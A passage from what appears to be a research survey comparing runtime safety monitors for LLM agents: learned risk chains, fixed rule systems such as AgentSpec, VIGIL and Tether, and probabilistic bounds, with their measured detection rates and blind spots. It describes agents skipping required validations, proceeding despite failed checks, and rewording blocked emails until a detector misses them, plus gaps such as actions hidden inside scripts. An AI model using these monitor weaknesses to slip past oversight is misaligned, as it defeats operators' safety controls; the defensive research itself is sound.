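The AUROC is (81 + 18/2)/100 = 0.90. Within either task it is 0.5, because the predictor cannot tell one attempt from another.

To separate the two effects, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues divide the pairs into those from the same task and LLM and those from different ones. If w is the share of same-task pairs, then

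pooled AUROC = w · (within-task AUROC) + (1 − w) · (cross-task AUROC).

In the Django example, w is 18%. It shrinks quickly as the number of tasks grows, and was 0.07% in a collection with ten attempts at each of 500 tasks. A monitor that detects failing runs would do well on the cross-task pairs, but so would one that only detects difficult tasks. A high pooled figure is therefore compatible with either explanation, and only the within-task figure can distinguish them.

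They computed both for about 80,000 SWE-agent runs:

| What the predictor uses | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns of the run | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| Failure rate in other runs of the task | 0.945 | 0.500 |

So the trace contains some information about the particular run, but only a little at first, and the amount grows slowly. In another collection, from a stronger LLM, the within-task figure stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 even after 20 turns.

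Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also rebuilt the automaton of Cho and colleagues. Its pooled AUROC on complete traces was 0.806, close to the published 0.799. After one turn, its AUROC was 0.565 pooled and 0.507 within tasks. Most of the fall from 0.806 to 0.507 comes from having seen only one turn, and the rest comes from measuring AUROC within tasks instead of pooling them.

They found another problem with testing a monitor after a fixed fraction of a run, such as 25%, as Cho and colleagues do. The 25% mark depends on the run's final length, which nobody knows during the run. The rebuilt automaton had an AUROC of 0.630 at this mark, but 0.566 at a fixed turn with about the same amount of trace. Final length alone gave an AUROC of 0.614.

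Failures also seem harder to predict for better agents. Across 17 LLMs, the within-task AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest and below 0.5 for the two strongest. These figures are noisy because each LLM had only about 60 same-task pairs on average.

### Whether repeated runs are the right test

An operator who has already decided to run a task needs to know whether this attempt is going worse than other attempts would. Comparing repeated runs of the same task tests this. Such comparisons may also help explain why the critic of Vasudev and colleagues did barely better than interventions at random steps, despite a pooled AUROC of 0.94.

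The test is too strict for other decisions. It excludes every task–LLM combination whose runs all succeed or all fail, and these made up 59% to 78% of the combinations in these collections. For example, if the feedback agent's task requires a database that it has no permission to open, every run fails. A monitor that stops the run after the third access error saves the remaining steps without losing a success, but the test doesn't count this saving because it excludes the task.

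The difficulty of a new task may also be unclear until the agent starts. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues built a predictor from each problem's text and the software project's name. On unseen tasks in the collection with the stronger LLM, its AUROC was 0.616, well below the 0.841 of Ge and colleagues. A predictor that used the agent's first turns reached 0.66 to 0.67. It scored at chance when comparing runs of the same task, so the first turns seem to contain information about the task that the description does not.

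A low early score can be due to the agent as well as the monitor. If success depends on a random choice that the LLM makes at step 15, no monitor can predict at step 5 whether the run will succeed.

Another useful test measures how much the trace adds to what the operator already knows. On LiveClawBench, a set of everyday assistant tasks, the failure rate in other runs of the same task by the same LLM predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.894. The complete trace alone gave 0.726, and both together gave 0.923. An operator with a record of earlier attempts therefore has most of the predictive information before the run begins.

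Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also estimated how accurate a monitor must be for stopping runs early to increase the number of solved tasks. They replayed recorded runs under a fixed token budget and had a simulated monitor stop bad runs after five turns, freeing tokens for other tasks. Stopping runs helped only when the within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the budget. Existing monitors scored 0.50 to 0.55 after five turns. This requirement does not apply to leaks or fires, where preventing one bad run can be worth losing many tasks.

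### The same question for violations

Monitors that estimate violation risk could also be detecting which tasks are dangerous, as the category check on SafetyDrift suggested. Dhodapkar and Pishori have several runs of each task, so they could test this by comparing safe and violating runs of the same task. The comparison would need tasks with both outcomes, which excludes all the communication tasks.

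In the household experiments, ProbGuard's advantage over random cancellation may also come partly from stopping the most dangerous tasks. Wang and colleagues learned a separate chain for each task, and a chain fitted to a task that usually goes wrong will tend to give high risk estimates from the start. A fairer baseline would cancel the tasks with the most violations in their 30 training runs. With the LLM at temperature zero, repeated runs may have differed too little to test whether ProbGuard can distinguish safe from unsafe runs of the same task.

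Violations may still be easier to predict within a task than failures. The success of a bug fix can depend on tests that the agent never sees, but the trace often contains signs of a coming leak. Suppose the feedback agent does the same task 20 times and leaks names in five runs. This gives 5 × 15 = 75 pairs of one run that leaks and one that doesn't. If the agent used the same tools in every run, a monitor whose states record only tool names gives all 20 runs the same risk just before the email, so its AUROC is 0.5. If the states also record whether the summary contains names, and the name detector makes no mistakes, the monitor ranks all 75 pairs correctly.

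## Learned risk models compared with fixed rules

If a detector could find names in the feedback agent's summary without error, the company would hardly need a Markov chain. A fixed rule could block every email in which the detector finds a name, which would stop the five leaking runs and none of the other fifteen. A Markov chain can give an earlier but less certain warning. The value of that warning depends on how much of a run's history a fixed rule can check, and on whether a violation can still be prevented at the last moment before it happens.

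### AgentSpec's rules

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language for fixed rules. A rule names an event that triggers it, the conditions to check, and the response if all of them hold. For the feedback agent, a rule could look like this:

- trigger: the agent is about to send an email;
- check: the address is outside the company and the text contains customer data;
- response: ask the user for approval.

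The trigger can also be the end of the task or a change in the surroundings, such as rain starting during a drive. Other possible responses are to stop the run, carry out a prepared action, or prompt the LLM to reconsider. Each condition is a Python function. Checking the conditions took 1 to 3 milliseconds on average, in runs that lasted 10 to 25 seconds.

The team tested the rules on 750 prompts that tell a coding agent to do something risky, such as posting sensitive files online. The agent tried to run code 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of these attempts. In 58 of the unflagged attempts, the code did not contain the fault that the prompt described. Excluding those, the rules flagged 333 of 364 attempts, or 91%, which is presumably the basis for the paper's figure of over 90%. The team also inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 of them harmless, so about one alarm in six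 was false.

The rules did better in simulated household tasks from SafeAgentBench, which ProbGuard's developers also used. Without rules, the agent carried out between 0% and 79% of the hazardous instructions, depending on the type of hazard. With rules, it carried out none, and its completion rate on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. Twelve rules covered 250 hazardous tasks, and a single rule about what the agent may pour liquid onto covered 96 of them. However, the team wrote these rules from the benchmark's descriptions of the risks, and a real household can contain hazards that no benchmark lists.

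Writing rules takes expertise, so Wang, Poskitt and Sun also had o1, an OpenAI model, write them. For household tasks, they report a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%, so these rules missed about three in ten unsafe cases. (Their results table gives 95.56% as the share of risky cases prevented, which is inconsistent with that recall.) Some of the rules were too narrow, such as one that protected only the files named in the examples. Others were too broad. Given a vague instruction about pouring liquids safely, o1 wrote a rule that banned all pouring, including watering plants.

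### Checks that raise task success

Correctly blocking an action can even help an agent complete its task. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested this on the airline tasks in τ²-Bench. The agent has a written policy on cancellations and changes, but the booking software executes any well-formed request, even one the policy forbids. In 78% of the failed runs with GPT-4o-mini, the final bookings were wrong although no tool had reported an error.

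The team placed four small deterministic checks between the agent and the software. The most important one looks up the booking and rejects a cancellation unless the fare, timing, insurance and flights already taken allow it. The agent receives the reason for the rejection and can plan again.

| GPT-4o-mini | Success without checks | Success with checks |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, 250 runs each | 29.6% | 42.0% |
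| Repetition with new random seeds, 750 runs each | 30.8% | 43.1% |

The probability of succeeding in all of five attempts at a task rose from 8% to 26%.

Success rises because τ²-Bench compares the final bookings with the correct ones, so a forbidden cancellation usually also makes the task fail. A correct check therefore interrupts almost only runs that were about to fail, and can ruin hardly any good ones. In Vasudev and colleagues' formula for the effect of an intervention, f is close to 100% for these runs. A monitor that intervenes at a predicted risk of 30% or 50% doesn't have this advantage.

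Checks can also block calls they should allow. A check on baggage was right in only 2 of its 42 blocks, while the cancellation check was right in all 161. Reddy and colleagues credit the cancellation check with almost the entire gain, but their own removal test supports this only weakly. Removing that check from a set of five lowered the success rate by just 2 points, while removing any of the others raised it by 3 to 6.

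The gain also depends on the software. In τ²-Bench's online shop, where the tools already reject many forbidden requests, the checks brought no improvement. With GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, success on the airline tasks rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the team ran that experiment only once. They also chose the four checks using the same 50 tasks on which they report results, so the gain on new tasks may be smaller.

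### Rules that remember earlier steps

Fixed rules can take an agent's history into account if the current state records it, although many rules check only the current action. In AgentSpec's formal definition, a condition checked before an action depends only on the current state and that action. If the state records whether the agent has read the customer file, for example, a rule can block every later outside email without any recorded runs or probabilities.

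Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, built a monitor whose rules can refer to any earlier part of the trace. It enforces the written instructions in skills, which are packages of guidance and tools that developers add to an agent. In one of their examples, an agent processes video from a car's dashboard camera. It estimates how the camera itself moved, then uses the estimate to mark other moving objects. The instructions require the agent to validate such intermediate results before using them:

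G (the agent uses x ⇒ it validated x at some earlier step).

The agent skips the validation. Each call is harmless on its own, and the final output passes a format check, but the run breaks the rule.

VIGIL converts the trace into events with named values, so the monitor can check whether the agent validated the same value it later used. An LLM translates the written instructions into formal rules about these events. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true, then checks every rule against the trace and the proposed call. If a rule fails, the solver identifies the call responsible.

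Li and colleagues compared VIGIL with three other monitors on 152 recorded runs. One of them, Progent, allows only tool calls that match a list of permissions.

| Monitor | Violations detected (of 72) | Benign runs flagged (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| LLM judge with the whole trace | 48 | 5 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

This collection suits VIGIL because the team looked for runs whose instructions contain a rule that a program can check against a trace. On SafeAgentBench, where a single call usually reveals the violation, VIGIL detected 94.4% of violations and AgentSpec 93.1%, and both raised very few false alarms. The comparison also treats AgentSpec's rules as if they had no memory, but their conditions can be Python functions that receive the whole trajectory, so a developer could add some of the missing memory by hand.

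When Li and colleagues removed file names and other arguments from VIGIL's events, its detection rate fell from 95.8% to 63.9%. Fixed rules depend on a good description of the trace as much as learned chains do. One of the three violations VIGIL missed happened inside a script that wrote an archive and then deleted the original file without the required check in between. The trace recorded only that the agent had run the script. False alarms mostly came from the LLM's translation of instructions into rules. In one case, the instructions restricted *bulk* changes to a calendar, but the translated rule left out "bulk" and blocked an ordinary change to one appointment.

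In 216 runs with published skills from companies such as NVIDIA and Databricks, VIGIL raised 44 alarms, and the team confirmed 34 of them as violations. One Databricks skill tells the agent to stop if a certain program is missing or out of date. The agent went ahead even though its version check did not confirm a suitable version.

### Labels that follow the data

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that can observe what happens inside a script. The monitor runs each command in an isolated copy of the file system and records the script's requests to the operating system. It uses these requests to determine which files the command read, copied or tried to send. It applies the command's file changes and forwards its network requests only if the policy permits them.

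Every file has a sensitivity label, and the labels travel with the data. In the paper's example, an agent uploads a public status report, which the policy allows. It then copies a confidential inventory over the report and repeats the upload command. Overwriting the report changed its label to "sensitive", so Tether blocks the second upload.

Tether also keeps a label T for the information that the agent itself has taken in. When the agent reads a file with label L, the update is

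T ← the higher of T and L,

and anything the agent writes afterwards receives at least the label T. For the feedback agent, this means that every summary written after reading the customer file counts as sensitive, including the harmless report on late deliveries. A policy that permits only public data to leave the company blocks them all. Sistla and colleagues note that developers could add an action that lowers a label. In this example, that action would have to rely on a name detector, so the rule would be only as reliable as the detector.

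Developers write Tether's policies in Lean 4, a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs. The Tether team proved, for example, that adding a permission can never override an existing prohibition, and that a blocked action leaves all labels unchanged. Developers can also check requirements for their own policy, such as that no sequence of actions, however long, will give the agent access to secret data. A learned chain can't provide such guarantees because it describes what the agent tends to do, not what the policy allows. The proofs cover only Tether's simplified actions. The team used automated tests to check the translation from operating-system requests to those actions.

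On two collections of coding-agent runs, Tether blocked 100% of the attacks in its scope. It also blocked 2.3% of the benign runs in one collection and 5.0% in the other. The scope excludes attacks that work through databases or background processes, which Tether can't trace in detail, and attacks that break no rule about data or privileges, so Tether might not stop every attack in these collections.

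### What a check before the action can enforce

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, examines which policies such checks can enforce at all. An ideal check never lets a violation through and never alters a run that complies. Ray proves that, with perfect detectors, an ideal check exists exactly when the policy meets two conditions:

- every violation is complete after a finite number of actions;
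- the check has enough memory to recognise which partial traces are still free of violations.

The rule "No customer data leaves the company" meets both conditions. So does a daily limit on payments to each recipient, which can be checked with one running total per recipient.

Ray's counterexample is the policy that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. If the check allows a payment, the confirmation may never come, and the payment has already gone through. If it blocks the payment, it may stop one that would have been confirmed. More memory doesn't help, because compliance depends on what happens after the payment. A learned chain might estimate that the agent confirms 98% of its payments, which would help an operator decide whether to accept the risk. But as Ray notes, prediction doesn't let a check enforce any more policies with certainty.

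The theorem also assumes that blocking an action has no effect on the outside world and cannot cause a violation. The unattended stove doesn't fit this assumption, because it stays on if the monitor stops the agent in the hallway. The stove is therefore a much better case for prediction than the email.

A fixed rule can also act early. If the walk back to the kitchen takes two minutes and the policy allows ten, the rule can raise the alarm after eight. Similarly, one of AgentSpec's driving rules increases the distances at which the car follows, yields and overtakes when the vehicle ahead is less than ten metres away. But someone has to know a suitable margin in advance, which is easy for the walk but hard for a left turn through busy traffic. A chain learned from simulated drives can supply an estimate where nobody can work out the margin.

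If a rule language has two counters that can both rise and fall, no algorithm can determine in every case whether a set of rules would ever block anything. An algorithm can determine this for a restricted language whose running totals only rise, as in spending limits.

### Imperfect detectors and agents that try again

With imperfect detectors, every check must trade missed violations against false alarms. Ray shows that for a single decision, the available information limits how good this trade-off can be, whatever rule or combination of rules is used. The same limit applies to a learned model that uses the same information. If neither the rule nor the chain uses the email's contents, replacing one with the other won't reveal whether this email contains names.

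A statistical guarantee for an imperfect detector also requires data. Ray calibrated 23 LLM judges to miss at most 5% of violations, and for every judge the procedure chose a threshold that blocked everything. This is probably due more to the small sample than to the judges. The sample contained only 35 violations, and Ray calibrated on half of them at a time, which is fewer than the 19 that the method's standard formula requires to certify a 5% miss rate, even for a judge that makes no mistakes.

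Blocking also changes what the agent does next. Ray describes two systems with identical recorded runs and equally good detectors. After a block, one finishes safely and the other proposes a new violation. Tests on recorded runs cannot distinguish the two systems, which limits the evaluations of both SafetyDrift and VIGIL.

In an experiment with 949 live runs, a check based on a small LLM reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4. It also blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and the share of completed tasks fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. When Ray repeated 389 of the tasks with and without the check, 34 attacks succeeded only without it and 5 succeeded only with it. Ray attributes those five to the check's influence on the agent, although ordinary variation between runs could explain some of them.

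### What an earlier warning adds

SafetyDrift's keyword baseline represents fixed rules poorly because it kept no record of earlier steps. A fixed rule could track the same state that SafetyDrift tracks, compute how a proposed call would change it, and block the call if the new state counts as a violation. On the test runs, this rule would catch every violation and flag no safe run, because it would apply the same definition of a violation that was used to label the runs.

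The chain therefore adds only an earlier warning, by an average of 3.7 steps. If blocking the email prevents the leak, the earlier warning can avoid wasted work and give a person more time to decide, but it doesn't make the customer data safer. It could also help the agent finish its task, for example if a warning before the summary leads the agent to use an anonymised file.

A chain can also give different risk figures for different situations. A rule that requires approval whenever the agent opens a sensitive file treats all tasks alike. With a chain for each type of task, the company could require approval when the risk is 85% and let the agent proceed when it is 2%. This is useful only if the figures are accurate, and the differences between SafetyDrift's figures come largely from the task category, which a fixed rule could also take into account.

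ProbGuard, proposed partly as a replacement for hand-written rules, spares experts from listing every situation that calls for an early alarm. The chain supplies a risk for each state, and the operator sets one limit on that risk. But experts still define the unsafe states and the predicates, and the constraints for each domain took 200 to 250 lines of Python. AgentSpec's twelve household rules also need Python functions, so it isn't clear which system takes more work.

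Wang, Wei and colleagues report that ProbGuard used 12.05% fewer tokens than AgentSpec. This lowers cost but doesn't show which system prevents more violations. On SafeAgentBench, AgentSpec's rules prevented every hazard in its developers' test with little loss on safe tasks, while ProbGuard reached its lowest unsafe rate only by stopping most runs before they were complete. The experiments were separate and measured completion differently, so they can't establish which system is safer, but they give no reason to think it is ProbGuard.

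### When the conditions are uncertain

Fixed rules can also work with probabilities, as in the bound that Solko-Breslin and colleagues compute for detectors and other tools that sometimes fail.

Suppose the company runs two programs that remove names from the summary, and each misses a particular name with probability 0.3. The name leaks only if both miss it. If the misses are independent, the probability of a leak is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. But both programs may have trouble with the same unusual names. If they always fail together, the probability is 0.3. In general,

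P(A and B) ≤ the smaller of P(A) and P(B).

With a risk limit of 10%, a monitor that assumes independence allows the email, while one that uses the upper bound blocks it. If either of two failures alone would cause a leak, the upper bound is the sum of their probabilities. For two failures with probability 0.3 each, the bound is 0.6, compared with 0.51 if they are independent.

The paper's example combines both cases. An agent takes a file that is sensitive with probability 0.9 and runs a redaction tool that fails with probability 0.1. It then merges the result with another file, which is sensitive with probability 0.2. The redacted file is sensitive with probability at most 0.1, so the merged file is sensitive with probability at most 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. Assuming independence gives 0.272. A monitor that blocks at 30% would therefore block if it used the upper bound, but not if it assumed independence.

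For longer traces, the exact bound requires a calculation over all 2ⁿ combinations of n yes/no facts. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore compute an approximation that takes much less work, and they prove that it is never below the exact bound.

They tested it on recorded runs of command-line and tool-calling agents, with a risk limit of 20%:

| Method | Command-line actions correctly blocked | Tool calls correctly blocked |
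|---|---|---|
| Approximate upper bound | 100% | 100% |
| Simulation that assumes independence | 60% | 88% |
| Separate threshold for each detector | 72% | 84% |

The approximation blocked no actions unnecessarily at this limit, and an average check took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds. However, a decision counted as correct if it matched the one given by the exact upper bound. This put the simulation at a likely disadvantage, because it assumes independence, which usually gives a lower risk than the worst case. The team also generated the detectors' error probabilities at random. The results therefore show that the approximation is fast and accurate, but not how many real leaks it would prevent.

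The bound becomes less useful in long runs. If an agent sends 20 emails and each may leak data with probability 5%, the worst-case probability of at least one leak is 100%, compared with 64% if the leaks are independent. The monitor would block even a careful agent, unless the operator knows enough about the correlations to lower the bound. The method also assumes that attackers cannot make the detectors fail more often than the stated probabilities imply.

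### Choosing and combining the approaches

| Approach | Handwork | Data needed | Guarantee | Typical failure | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule for one action (AgentSpec, airline checks) | Each rule and its conditions | None | Blocks the action whenever the conditions hold | Missing history; rules that are too broad or too narrow | 1–3 ms in AgentSpec |
| Rule for the whole trace (VIGIL, Tether) | Written policy; in Tether, also sensitivity labels | None | Exact verdict on the recorded events; in Tether, also proofs about the policy | Events missing from the trace; harmless uses of sensitive data blocked | 0.3 s in VIGIL, plus 4 s for the LLM's translation |
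| Bound for uncertain detectors | Rules, and a description of how each tool passes on sensitive data | Error rates of the detectors | Never below the true risk if the error rates are right | Bound close to 100% in long runs | 0.2–0.3 s in agent tests |
| Learned chain (ProbGuard, SafetyDrift) | States, definition of a violation, risk limit | Recorded runs, including violations | Statistical at best, and only with far more traces than the experiments used | False alarms; states that are too coarse; outdated probabilities | Under 0.05 s with stored results, plus any LLM call to determine the state |

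Existing systems mix learned risk models with fixed rules. ProbGuard combines a rule's countdown with its learned chain. Baheri and Wei use a model learned from logs to decide which actions a fixed filter should permit.

For the feedback agent, the company could let a fixed rule block forbidden emails and use a chain for milder decisions, such as when to ask a person. The two affect each other. In the chain from earlier, the agent leaks data with probability 0.1 per step after reading the customer file, which gives a total risk of 25%. Suppose the company adds a name detector that blocks nine out of ten leaking emails, and the agent carries on as before after a block. The probability of a leak falls to 0.01 per step, and the other 0.09 is added to the probability of staying in the same state:

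r = 0.69r + 0.01, so r = 0.01/0.31 ≈ 3.2%.

With the invented costs from earlier, stopping the run was worthwhile above a risk of 4.8%, and asking a person above 0.2%. The company should now ask a person but no longer stop the run. If it kept the old chain, the monitor would still stop the agent, based on the 25% risk for an agent without the detector.

The developers therefore need new traces, recorded with the rule in place. The 3.2% is only a guess until they know how the agent reacts to a block. If the agent kept rewording each blocked email until one got past the detector, the risk would return to 25%.
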